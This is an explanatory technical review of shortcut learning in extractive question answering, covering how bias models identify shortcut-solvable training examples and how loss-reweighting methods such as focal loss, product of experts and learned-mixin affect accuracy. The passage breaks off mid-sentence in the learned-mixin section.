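# Down-weighting biased training examples in question answering: effects on out-of-domain and in-domain accuracy

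## What are dataset shortcuts in question answering?

In extractive question answering, a model receives a question and a passage and marks the words in the passage that answer the question. Researchers train these models on large datasets of questions with known answers. A model can often score well on one of these datasets without understanding much of the passage, because the answers follow patterns. For example, they tend to appear near words from the question or early in the passage. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer without the understanding the task should test, and it may stop working on questions from other sources. One remedy is to find the training examples that a shortcut can solve and give them less weight in training. This may not improve accuracy on datasets the model has never seen, and it may lower accuracy on the original dataset.

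### The task and its scores

The best-known dataset for the task is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, built from 107,785 questions about paragraphs in 536 Wikipedia articles. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, picked out one of its easy questions, about a hacking attack on a film studio. Shortened and reworded, the passage runs:

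> In November 2014, hackers attacked Sony Pictures and released e-mails between its executives. Several were about the production of the film *Spectre*. The film's producers later issued a statement.

The question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" and the answer is "November 2014".

Most models choose two positions in the passage, where the answer starts and where it ends. The baseline in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) is typical. It feeds the question and passage together into BERT, a language model that Google researchers had already trained on general text. For each passage word *i*, it computes the probability that the answer starts there, *p*<sub>start</sub>(*i*), and the probability that it ends there, *p*<sub>end</sub>(*i*). The output is the span from *i* to *j* with the largest product *p*<sub>start</sub>(*i*) × *p*<sub>end</sub>(*j*).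 If "November" has a start probability of 0.8 and "2014" an end probability of 0.9, the span "November 2014" scores 0.72 and no other span can score higher. Training raises the log-probability of the correct start and end on each example, and a method can make some examples count for less at this step.

The two standard scores are exact match (EM) and F1. EM is the percentage of predictions identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted words that are in the answer) and recall (the share of the answer's words that are in the prediction). For the Sony question, "2014" has precision 1 and recall 1/2, for an F1 of 0.67, while "In November 2014" has precision 2/3 and recall 1, for an F1 of 0.8. Neither prediction is an exact match. Both scores ignore punctuation and articles, and if a question has several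 reference answers, the best match counts.

EM is a strict measure even for people, whose answers on the SQuAD test set scored 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues attributed most of the mismatches to inessential words at the edges of answers. A model trained on one dataset can therefore lose EM on another because it has learned the first dataset's conventions for where an answer begins and ends.

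### Five shortcuts in one passage

The Sony question is easy in at least five ways, and none of them requires any grasp of what happened.

The question about Sony opens with "when", and the passage contains only one date, so that word alone was enough to find the answer. Sugawara and colleagues tested how well this kind of type matching works by giving BiDAF, a neural reading model that predates BERT, only the first few words of each SQuAD question. BiDAF scored 77.2 F1 with full questions, 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with the first two and 14.9 with only the first.

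The question also shares more words with the first sentence ("hackers", "Sony", "Pictures", "e-mail") than with either of the others. The same researchers found that the sentence most like the question contains the answer for 76.3% of SQuAD questions. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) later kept only that sentence from each passage, and a large BERT model still scored 68.5 F1, against 91.5 on the full passages. A model that finds the right sentence must still choose which words in it to mark as the answer, so it usually combines this shortcut with another.

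A related but finer-grained shortcut is to choose text close to words from the question. For example, "November 2014" is right beside "hackers". In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) measure this distance as the number of words between the answer and the nearest question word, and trace the observation to 2017 work on SQuAD.

A model could also find the answer by position alone, because it is in the first sentence. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training examples (32%) have their answer in the first sentence. When they trained BERT on only those examples, it scored 85.81 F1 on development questions with first-sentence answers and 12.12 on the rest. Its overall F1 was 37.48, compared with 85.06 when trained on a random sample of the same size.

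The remaining shortcut is to ignore the question and guess whatever looks most like an answer, such as a prominent name or date. This works poorly on SQuAD, where the large BERT model of Sugawara and colleagues fell to 12.0 F1 when they removed every word of the question. They had trained it on normal questions, though, and a model trained without questions could do better.

In practice, these patterns combine. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) describes a heuristic that combines type matching with closeness to words from the question. In its example, the question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church, and the passage gives three date ranges for three buildings. All three match the expected answer type, but only one is next to the church's name. When the researchers checked their own neural model's answers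 by hand, the heuristic fit 44 of 50 correct answers and accounted for about 35 of 55 errors. The errors are better evidence that the model behaves like the heuristic, because a correct answer that fits the heuristic could also come from understanding the passage.

Mikula and colleagues examine seven shortcuts, including a preference for short answers and a reliance on overall keyword similarity between question and answer. Two of the seven, which they identified themselves, are how many names of the right type the passage contains and where the answer appears relative to the question's subject.

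An example is biased with respect to a shortcut if the shortcut alone can solve it. A biased example can still be a fair question with a correct answer, as the Sony question is. If the first sentence of the Sony passage were moved to the end, the question would become an anti-shortcut example for the first-sentence rule, because that rule would give a wrong answer, though type matching would still give the correct one.

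A model does not necessarily depend on the shortcuts available in its training data. When Ko and colleagues trained BERT on the whole of SQuAD, it scored 88.68 F1 on first-sentence answers and 88.61 on the others, so a skew affecting a third of the training data had no visible effect. But models can learn to rely on shortcuts when the training data contains no counterexamples. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained models on examples that the position, word-matching and type-matching shortcuts could all solve, then tested them on examples where only one of the three worked. The models had learned the position shortcut most readily, along with some mixture of the others.

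### How shortcuts enter a dataset

These patterns can arise without anyone intending them. SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote up to five questions on a paragraph in about four minutes, with the paragraph in front of them. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked them to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting. But people who write a question while looking at a sentence tend to reuse its nouns, and names such as Sony Pictures are hard to paraphrase.

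The source texts also contribute to shortcuts. SQuAD passages average 137 tokens (roughly, words), so they rarely contain many dates or people to choose from. A simple statistical model in the original SQuAD paper scored 72.1 F1 on questions with date answers, compared with 51.0 overall. According to the paper, dates and numbers usually have only a few plausible candidates. Encyclopedia paragraphs also tend to open with their main point, which may be why so many questions are about first sentences.

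Shortcuts also depend on how a dataset pairs questions with passages. For NewsQA, a dataset built on CNN articles, question writers saw only a headline and summary, and other people found the answers in the full article. The answer lies in the sentence most similar to the question for 46.3% of NewsQA questions, well below SQuAD's share. Part of that difference is due to length, since NewsQA articles have about 30 sentences and SQuAD passages about five. Questions and passages can still overlap in wording when the questions are collected first. TriviaQA's passages, for example, come from web searches for its quiz questions, and search engines rank pages higher when they share words with the query.

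A held-out test set from the same source cannot expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. The SQuAD team split its articles at random into training, development and test sets, so a regularity in one set appears in the others at about the same rate. First-sentence answers, for example, make up 32% of the training set and 34% of the development set. On a biased example, a model that uses the shortcut and a model that understands the passage both answer correctly. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) makes this objection to average test scores in general, because they can be excellent when superficial cues usually give the right answer.

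### Two kinds of out-of-domain test

Adversarial SQuAD is a challenge set, a test set on which a particular shortcut fails. It adds one misleading sentence to the end of each passage. Its AddSent procedure swaps some of the question's nouns, adjectives, names and numbers for antonyms or near neighbours, then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. About 50 grammatical rules are used to combine the altered question and fake answer into a statement. Crowdworkers repair the grammar and throw out any sentence that conflicts with the true answer. For the Sony question, the result might be "Hackers got into the Paramount Pictures e-mail system in June 2009." A person can see that this sentence is about another studio, but it contains a date close to a string of words from the question and resembles the question more than the sentence containing the true answer does.

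AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. It tries several added sentences on each model and keeps the most damaging one, which exaggerates the drop somewhat. AddOneSent, a milder version, picks a sentence at random, and the same models average 46.6 on it. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 on AddOneSent, so the added sentences mislead people very little.

A challenge set can clearly show whether a model relies on the shortcuts it breaks, but it reveals little about other shortcuts. Adversarial SQuAD adds a distracting sentence to the end of each passage, which defeats word matching but doesn't affect a model that looks only at the first sentence. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) lists a successor that inserts the distracting sentence at varying places, as well as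 challenge sets that alter the question or change the correct answer.

The alternative is to test on datasets that other people collected from other texts for their own purposes. The results are closer to what a user of the model would care about, but they are harder to interpret because topic, passage length, question style and answer conventions all change together. A gain or loss may therefore not have anything to do with shortcuts. Mikula and colleagues warn that the new dataset may also share the old one's shortcuts if similar annotators or methods produced both. Ho and colleagues distinguish robustness, which is withstanding adversarial examples, from generalisation, which is doing well on data from a different distribution. A training method could plausibly improve one without changing the other.

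### The MRQA datasets

Most comparisons of the second kind use data from the 2019 Machine Reading for Question Answering (MRQA) shared task, a public competition for which Fisch and colleagues converted 18 datasets into one extractive format. *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (Wu, Moosavi and colleagues, 2020) trained on five of these datasets and tested out-of-domain performance on six others.

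| Dataset | Questions from | Passages from | Questions written independently of passage | Training examples | Evaluation examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training* | | | | | |
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | No | 86,588 | 10,507 |
| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | No | 72,928 | 5,904 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia websites | Web snippets | Yes | 61,688 | 7,785 |
| NewsQA | Crowdworkers | News articles | Yes | 74,160 | 4,212 |
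| Natural Questions | Google searches | Wikipedia | Yes | 104,071 | 12,836 |
| *Out-of-domain test* | | | | | |
| DROP | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | No | – | 1,503 |
| RACE | Exam writers | English exams | No | – | 674 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical experts | Science abstracts | Yes | – | 1,504 |
| TextbookQA | Domain experts | School textbooks | No | – | 1,503 |
| RelationExtraction | Templates | Wikipedia | Yes | – | 2,948 |
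| DuoRC | Crowdworkers | Film plots | Yes | – | 1,501 |

The test datasets pose different problems. DROP's questions focus on quantities. DuoRC's question writers read one plot summary of a film, but the passage is another summary of the same film, which limits the wording that the question and passage share. RelationExtraction uses templates to turn stored facts, such as where a person studied, into questions. Its passages average only 30 tokens, so the first sentence, or the sentence most similar to the question, will often be the whole passage.

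Conversion changed some of these datasets considerably. Every answer has to appear word for word in the passage, and the organisers cut passages after 800 tokens. They also removed the multiple-choice options from RACE and TextbookQA, the DROP questions whose answers are not in the text, and the irrelevant paragraphs that had made HotpotQA's questions harder. Scores on the converted versions are therefore not comparable with scores on the originals.

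Wu and colleagues weight the six test datasets equally in their average, so RACE's 674 questions count as much as RelationExtraction's 2,948. Because RACE has so few questions, a model with an EM of around 20 on it has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of questions alone, which is as large as many of the gains that debiasing studies report.

Wu and colleagues report that down-weighting biased examples raised average EM on the six unseen datasets, by around two points for a model trained on Natural Questions alone. It is uncertain whether this gain exceeds noise. They report larger gains where the training data were more biased, which may mean that the amount of bias predicts the benefit. They also found that accuracy rose on held-out questions from the training dataset, where earlier methods had lowered it or at best preserved it. It is not clear why a model that relies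 less on shortcuts should do better on those questions if the shortcuts still work there.

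## How are biased training examples identified?

Checking tens of thousands of training questions for shortcuts by hand would be slow, so researchers automate it, usually with a bias model. A bias model is deliberately limited so that it can answer only by using a shortcut. If it answers a training example correctly, the example counts as biased.

### Four bias models

Wu and colleagues use four bias models and train a separate set for each training dataset. Three receive only part of the input, and the fourth is a weak network that receives the full input.

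- The question-word model receives the whole passage, but only the "when", "where" or similar word from the question.
- The similar-sentence model receives the question and the one passage sentence most similar to it, as judged by Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors for comparison. Its training data leaves out examples with the answer in another sentence.
- The no-question model receives only the passage.
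- The shallow model is a cut-down BiDAF with small word vectors and one recurrent layer instead of two. Its purpose is to catch simple patterns that the other three miss.

Each bias model has to score the same examples that will later train the main model. Networks can memorise their training answers, so a bias model that scored its own training examples would get many of them right without using the shortcut, and far too many would look biased. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues split the data into two halves, train one copy of each bias model on each half, and use each copy to score only the other half.

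### From a prediction to a weight

The score is a bias weight between 0 and 1. Let *b*(*i*) be the bias model's probability that the answer starts at word *i*, and let *g* be the correct starting word. The weight for the start position is

β<sub>start</sub> = *b*(*g*) if *g* is the bias model's top choice, and 0 otherwise.

The end position has its own weight, calculated in the same way. If the question-word model gives "November" a start probability of 0.7, the Sony question has a start weight of 0.7. If the passage also dated the producers' statement, and the model gave that date 0.5 and "November" 0.4, the start weight would be 0 because the position with the highest probability would be wrong. The training method reduces an example's influence as its weight rises, so examples on which the shortcut fails keep their full influence.

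Other studies define the weight differently. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* by Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) has no zero rule and uses the probability of the correct answer even when the bias model prefers another. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) studies a different task, in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. Its bias model reads only the hypothesis, and each example's importance in training is roughly the inverse of that model's confidence. If this means confidence in the bias model's own prediction, right or wrong, the method also down-weights the most useful examples, which are those where the shortcut fails.

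Bias weights do not depend on the main model, so other researchers can reuse them. In *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework*, Wang and Lee (2026) applied Wu and colleagues' weights to a different pre-trained model, ELECTRA-small.

### How many examples are biased

The table gives the percentage of training examples that each of the four bias models answers correctly.

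| Dataset | Question word | Similar sentence | No question | Shallow | At least one | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 17.9 | 51.9 | 8.8 | 32.7 | 61.9 | 3.4 |
| HotpotQA | 26.8 | 56.5 | 18.2 | 45.1 | 74.5 | 6.9 |
| TriviaQA | 29.6 | 41.6 | 26.8 | 21.3 | 58.1 | 6.2 |
| NewsQA | 16.2 | 11.4 | 7.9 | 17.4 | 31.8 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions | 47.5 | 51.0 | 38.5 | 38.7 | 64.8 | 23.2 |

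In every dataset except NewsQA, most examples can be solved by at least one of the four bias models. Deleting all of these examples would leave only a quarter of HotpotQA. HotpotQA is the most biased dataset by the "at least one" column, but Natural Questions is by far the most biased by the "all four" column. Both figures depend on the set of bias models used, since adding a fifth could only raise the share of examples solved by at least one model and lower the share solved by all of them.

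The bias models also tend to solve the same examples. All four solve 23.2% of the examples in Natural Questions, compared with about 4% if their successes were independent. Some of this overlap follows from the design, because the question-word model receives everything that the no-question model does. But the models would also overlap if some questions were simply easy.

### Rules instead of models

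A rule can sort examples without any training. Shinoda and colleagues wrote one for each of three shortcuts. An example counts as solvable by position if the answer is in the first sentence, and by word matching if the answer is in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question. It counts as solvable by type matching if the answer is a named entity and the passage contains no other entity of that type. (They set aside answers that are not named entities.)

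Shinoda and colleagues point out that their rules are easy to reproduce, while a bias model's output depends on its architecture and random seed. However, the rules give only a yes-or-no label. The position and word-matching rules are also lenient, because they check only whether the answer is in the right sentence, not whether a model could pick out the right words. Sugawara and colleagues found that the most similar sentence contains the answer to 76.3% of SQuAD questions, but the similar-sentence model answers only 51.9% correctly. The two studies measure similarity differently, so the difficulty of picking out the right words explains only part of the gap.

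Mikula and colleagues measure a numerical feature of each example, such as the distance between the answer and the nearest question word, and split the examples into two groups at the cutoff that makes the gap in BERT's accuracy as large as possible. A different model might therefore give a different cutoff. For distance, the cutoff is seven words, which puts 1,651 of SQuAD's 10,570 validation examples in the group that BERT answers less accurately.

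A method can also combine rules with a bias model. Mikula and colleagues train a bias model only on the examples in the easier group. The resulting models correctly answer 18% to 59% of the easier examples, depending on the shortcut, and 4% to 19% of the others. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (2026) uses a similar method for questions about videos of colliding objects. Some questions include a condition such as "without the yellow ball", but the correct answer describes a collision that happens in the video anyway, so a model can ignore the condition and still be right. The method finds these questions automatically from a log of the collisions and trains a bias model on them.

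### Detection without a named shortcut

All of these approaches, except perhaps the shallow model, require someone to specify the shortcut in advance. Several others avoid this by assuming that shortcuts are simpler than the intended solution, so a weak model will mostly learn shortcuts.

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) use a BERT with 4 million parameters as the bias model for a main model with 110 million. They trained the small model on language inference and examined 1,000 training examples on which it was confidently wrong. In 43% of them, it had predicted a contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation word. In another 43%, it had predicted that the hypothesis followed from the premise, and the two sentences shared many words. Researchers had already identified both shortcuts by hand, but the small model learned them without being given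 that information.

The same researchers tested the method on extractive question answering. They used product-of-experts training, which multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of a fixed bias model. After training, they used the main model alone. The table shows F1 on SQuAD and on the two versions of Adversarial SQuAD.

| Model | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 41.1 | 16.0 | 18.6 |
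| BERT, ordinary training | 88.7 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| BERT, product of experts | 83.1 | 54.9 | 58.4 |
| BERT, product of experts plus ordinary training loss | 86.5 | 56.8 | 61.0 |

Product-of-experts training alone lowered the SQuAD score by 5.6 points and barely improved the scores on the adversarial sets. Adding back some of the ordinary training loss improved all three scores, although SQuAD remained about two points below the baseline. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the small model had also learned useful information about the task, which the main model should not have discarded completely. They don't report how much these results vary between runs, so it is hard to know how much to trust gains of two or three points.

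Utama and colleagues limit the training data instead of the size of the model. They train a copy of the main model on a small random sample, 2,000 examples for language inference, and use it to score the rest. They had found that BERT learns an artificial shortcut very early in training, before it learns the task. To check whether the result depended on the sample, they trained ten of these models and tested each on examples that a simple word-overlap model could or could not solve. Accuracy was 79–85% on the first group and 56–59% on the second, apart from one run that failed and guessed at random. The models clearly rely on word overlap, but random guessing would score only 33% on the second group, so they must also have learned other shortcuts or part of the real task. The study did not include extractive question answering.

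A weak model meant to identify biased examples can easily learn too much. When Sanh and colleagues used a 41-million-parameter bias model for language inference, the main model's accuracy on the original dataset fell to 28%. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) found that the main model always did poorly when they trained a smaller model first and then froze it. They suggest that the smaller model had learned "far more than just the bias", so the main model was avoiding valid ways to solve the task.

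One method trains both models together. The smaller model has an extra training loss of its own, which encourages it to learn the simple patterns. A further constraint discourages the two models from using the same information. If both use it, their combined prediction counts it twice, and training removes it from one of them. The method has no fixed list of biased examples, because the split of patterns between the models develops during training.

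Clark and colleagues tested this on questions about images, using a dataset in which the most common answer to each type of question differs between training and test. Accuracy on the shifted test set rose from 57.7% to 66.1%, and to 68.4% when they also used the smaller model to rule out very unlikely answers. This second version lowered accuracy on questions like those in training from 77.0% to 74.0%. A bias model designed by hand for this shortcut reached 70.3% on the shifted test set. They used examples from the shifted distributions to choose one setting of the method, an advantage that a user facing an unknown shortcut would not have.

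### Miscalibrated bias models

Bias weights are probabilities, and they may be wrong even if the bias model has found the right shortcut. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows why calibration matters for methods such as product of experts, which in effect divide the bias model's probabilities out of the training data.

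Suppose a question has two equally common answers, A and B. The real evidence gives A a probability of 0.6, and the shortcut independently gives it 0.7. These are odds of 1.5 and 2.33, which multiply to 3.5, or a probability of 0.78. If the bias model correctly estimates 0.7, dividing by its odds recovers 1.5, and the main model learns the correct probability of 0.6. But an overconfident bias model might estimate 0.9, or odds of 9. Dividing 3.5 by 9 gives 0.39, or a probability of 0.28, so the main model overcorrects for the shortcut and wrongly learns to answer B.

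Xiong and colleagues proved that, once the calibration error passes a certain threshold, larger errors reduce out-of-domain accuracy. They then measured the average calibration error of four bias models for language inference and fact verification (deciding whether evidence supports a claim), and found it was between 3.0 and 9.8 percentage points. Refitting the probabilities to match how often each model was right reduced the error to between 0.9 and 4.5 points.

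With product-of-experts training, the correction raised accuracy on a fact-verification challenge set from 62.0% to 65.9%. On a language-inference set where word overlap is misleading, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.7%, but this gain is less certain because the standard deviations across five runs were 3.4 and 1.5 points. One of the four training methods tested did worse on the language-inference set after the correction.

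Utama and colleagues deliberately look for an overconfident bias model, one that is right 60–70% of the time but gives more than 90% of its predictions a confidence above 0.9. They argue that overconfidence helps to separate biased examples from the rest. But when Xiong and colleagues calibrated a bias model of this kind, accuracy rose by about 1.6 points on the original language-inference data and 1.7 on the challenge set. This suggests overconfidence is at best unnecessary.

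Miscalibration also arises in extractive question answering, which these experiments did not cover. Mikula and colleagues found that their bias models often gave biased examples a probability close to 1, which pushed the main model to avoid the correct answers to those examples. They had to scale the probabilities down, and the best amount of scaling differed between shortcuts. Miscalibration would matter less for the weights of Wu and colleagues in one respect, because the simplest correction leaves each model's top choice unchanged. The same examples would still have a weight of zero, and only the other weights would change. The percentages in the table of biased examples would also stay the same.

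### Biased or just easy?

Even a perfectly calibrated bias model cannot distinguish biased examples from merely easy ones. Many fair questions have an answer stated plainly in one sentence. The similar-sentence model can take both that sentence and the question as input, so it may answer correctly for the same reasons a person would.

Testing a bias model on other datasets is a rough check of whether it relies on a pattern specific to one dataset, because such a pattern should fail elsewhere. Wu and colleagues tested their Natural Questions bias models on the six unseen MRQA datasets. The question-word model fell from 47.5% correct to an average of 12.3%, and the no-question model from 38.5% to 8.1%, so each kept about a quarter of its accuracy or less. The similar-sentence model kept half, falling from 51.0% to 25.5%, which is about the same share as an ordinary BERT model, which fell from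 63.7% to 34.0%. Finding the answer in the most similar sentence therefore seems to be no more specific to Natural Questions than the full model's approach. It could still be a shortcut that works on many datasets, but a high weight from this bias model is weak evidence that an example is harmful.

Comparison with people is more direct. SQuAD's validation set has answers from three annotators, and Mikula and colleagues used them to test whether people also do worse on the examples that a rule marks as harder for models. They found a considerable difference only for answer length, probably because people find it harder to agree on where a long answer begins and ends. For the other features they tested, difficulty for people explains little of the gap in model accuracy. This supports treating those features as shortcuts, but it does not validate the bias weights of Wu and colleagues, which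 come from different models and have not been compared with human performance.

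## How does a training method down-weight them?

Most of these methods change the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and leave the dataset and the model unchanged. The easiest way to compare them is to look at how strongly each one pushes the model towards the correct answer on the same training example.

Suppose only three words in a passage could start the answer, and the first is correct. The main model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the bias model gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In a real passage every word is a candidate, and training treats the answer's start and end separately, but the arithmetic is the same.

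A model computes a raw score for each candidate and converts the scores into probabilities. The ordinary loss is −log *p*<sub>c</sub>, where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the probability of the correct candidate. Its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each score, is *p*<sub>c</sub> − 1 for the correct candidate and the candidate's own probability for each of the others. Training moves the scores against the gradient. If the correct candidate has a probability of 0.60 and the other two have 0.30 and 0.10, the example pushes the correct score up with a strength of 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 and the other two down with strengths equal to their probabilities.

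The table shows how strongly each method pushes up the correct candidate's score. In the last column, the main model is the same but the shortcut fails, so the bias model gives 0.8 to the second candidate and 0.1 to the correct one. The two distillation rows assume a teacher model that gives the candidates probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03.

| Method | Push when the shortcut is right | Push when the shortcut is wrong |
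|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Removal | 0 | 0.40 |
| Simple weighting | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Debiased focal loss (γ = 2) | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Product of experts | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Learned-mixin (*g* = 0.5) | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Plain distillation | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.13 | 0.27 |

### Removing examples or shrinking their loss

The crudest method deletes every example that the bias model answers correctly and trains on the rest. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) used it as a baseline. One of the paper's bias models, which ignored word order, was right on 81.2% of test examples from SNLI and 66.1% of development examples from MNLI, the two large datasets for natural language inference. Deleting the examples this model answers correctly would therefore remove most of either training set. Some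 of those examples would be ones it got right by chance, since random guessing among three labels is right a third of the time.

Simple weighting keeps every example but multiplies its loss by one minus the bias weight β:

loss = −(1 − β) log *p*<sub>c</sub>

With β = 0.8, the push on the correct score falls from 0.40 to 0.08. The last column shows 0.36 because the table omits Wu and colleagues' zero rule, which would keep the push at 0.40.

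Debiased focal loss, from Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, adds an exponent:

loss = −(1 − β)<sup>γ</sup> log *p*<sub>c</sub>

(The formula in Mahabadi and colleagues' paper lacks the minus sign, which *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) includes.) Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary training, and 1 gives simple weighting. Mahabadi and colleagues use 2 by default, which multiplies the loss in the example by 0.04 and leaves a push of 0.016.

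A larger exponent can over-correct for the shortcut. In a set of 100 training examples with three candidates each, the shortcut might point to the right candidate 80 times, and the bias model might correctly estimate the candidates' chances as 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Simple weighting reduces the 80 examples to a total weight of 80 × 0.2 = 16 and the other 20 to 20 × 0.9 = 18. The shortcut is then right in 47% of the weighted data, still above the 33% expected by chance. With γ = 2, the totals are 3.2 and 16.2, so the shortcut is right only 16% of the time, and with removal it is never right. In both cases, the main model could lower its loss by learning to avoid the shortcut's answer, which is a new shortcut and no more useful than the old one.

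### Multiplying the two models' probabilities

Product of experts uses all of the bias model's probabilities, and not only the one for the correct answer. For each candidate *k*, it multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

*q*<sub>k</sub> = *p*<sub>k</sub>*b*<sub>k</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub>

loss = −log *q*<sub>c</sub>

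In the example, the products are 0.48, 0.03 and 0.01, which add up to 0.52. The combined probability of the correct candidate is 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.92, and the push on its score is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. Simple weighting gives nearly the same result here, but only by coincidence.

The two methods differ most when the shortcut fails. If the bias model gives the second candidate the highest probability, the combined probability of the correct one is only 0.19, and the push doubles from 0.40 to 0.81. Simple weighting can never raise it above 0.40. Sanh and colleagues point out that the main model keeps receiving a strong push on such examples even after it answers them correctly. Suppose its probabilities have reached 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. Ordinary training would push with a strength of 0.05, but product of experts pushes with 0.26, because the main model has to outweigh the bias model's mistake. Product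 of experts therefore puts the most emphasis on examples that contradict the shortcut. It would also emphasize mislabeled examples, since the bias model will often confidently predict a different answer from the label.

He and colleagues work out the gradient in two extreme cases. If the bias model is certain and right, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the example. The gradient is the same as in ordinary training if the bias model gives every candidate the same probability. Their debiased models converged slowly, so the researchers trained BERT for eight epochs (passes through the data) instead of four.

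Multiplying makes sense, as in the earlier calibration example, when the shortcut and the rest of the input provide evidence that is independent once the answer is known. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) derive the rule under this assumption in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. The full rule also divides by how common each answer is, but they leave out this step in practice. In the count of 100 examples above, the bias model already accounts for the shortcut, so a main model with no other evidence would assign each candidate a probability of one third, neither using nor avoiding the shortcut.

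Clark et al. and He et al. train the bias model first and then freeze it. Mahabadi et al. train the bias model and the main model together, but stop the bias model's loss from changing any parts the two share, so that the main model does not learn the shortcut through those parts.

### Two failures on synthetic data

Clark and colleagues added artificial shortcuts to MNLI to test when these methods fail. Each shortcut was a token at the start of the hypothesis, either 0, 1 or 2, with each value standing for one of the three labels. The bias model received only this token as input. In the main test set the token was random, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

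They built three versions of the data:

- In the Indicator version, the token matched the correct label 80% of the time.
- In the Excluder version, it matched only 3% of the time, so it ruled out one label but did not help to choose between the other two.
- In the Dependent version, a second token at the end of the hypothesis showed whether the first could be trusted. For 80% of examples the first token was right 90% of the time, and for the rest it was random.

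The table gives accuracy on the test set with random tokens. The last row is for a model also trained on random tokens, whose accuracy is the best a debiasing method could be expected to reach.

| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Simple weighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
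| No shortcut in training | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Simple weighting did poorly on the Excluder data. The bias model could rule out one label and gave the other two about 0.5 each, so nearly every example had a weight of about 0.5 and the examples' relative weights barely changed. Clark and colleagues conclude that weighting methods need at least a few bias-free examples to emphasize. Product of experts did much better because it also uses the probabilities of the wrong answers, including the very low probability of the label that the token ruled out.

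The same thing could happen in question answering. If a "when" question has a passage with two dates, type matching narrows the answer to two candidates, and the bias model might give each a probability of 0.5. A dataset full of such questions would have a strong shortcut but nearly uniform weights.

Product of experts had its own problem on the Dependent data. The bias model did not receive the second token, so it relied on the first one equally in every example. The main model received both tokens. When the second token showed that the first was random, the main model learned to offset the bias model's misplaced confidence by lowering the probability of whichever label the first token indicated.

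The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Across the whole dataset, the first token indicates the correct label about 79% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × ⅓), so the bias model should give that label a probability of about 0.79 and each of the others 0.11. If the token is random and there is no other evidence, the combined probabilities should all be one third, which requires the main model to give the indicated label only about 0.06. The real main model also used the sentences, and it gave that label 22.5% on average, where an unbiased model would give 33%. The bias model is absent at test time, so the main model's predictions are biased against the indicated label.

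### Learning how far to trust the bias model

Clark and colleagues' remedy is the learned-mixin, which raises the bias model's probabilities to a power *g* before multiplying:

*q*<sub>k</sub> = *p*<sub>k</sub>*b*<sub>k</sub><sup>*g*</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub><sup>*g*</sup>

The main model computes *g* for each example from its own representation of that example. A *g* of 0 removes the bias model's influence, 1 gives product of experts, and higher values exaggerate the bias model's preferences. The formula for *g* allows only positive values, so the main model cannot reverse those preferences. On the Dependent data, *g* was almost 0 where the first token was random and averaged 1.91 elsewhere. The main model then gave the indicated label 34.5% on the random examples, close to the unbiased 33%.

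However, this freedom also lets the main model set *g* near zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself, as in ordinary training. Roughly this happened in extractive question answering, where *g* averaged 0.13 in one experiment on Adversarial SQuAD. At that value, the push in the three-candidate example would be 0.34 instead of the original 0.40.

To prevent this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

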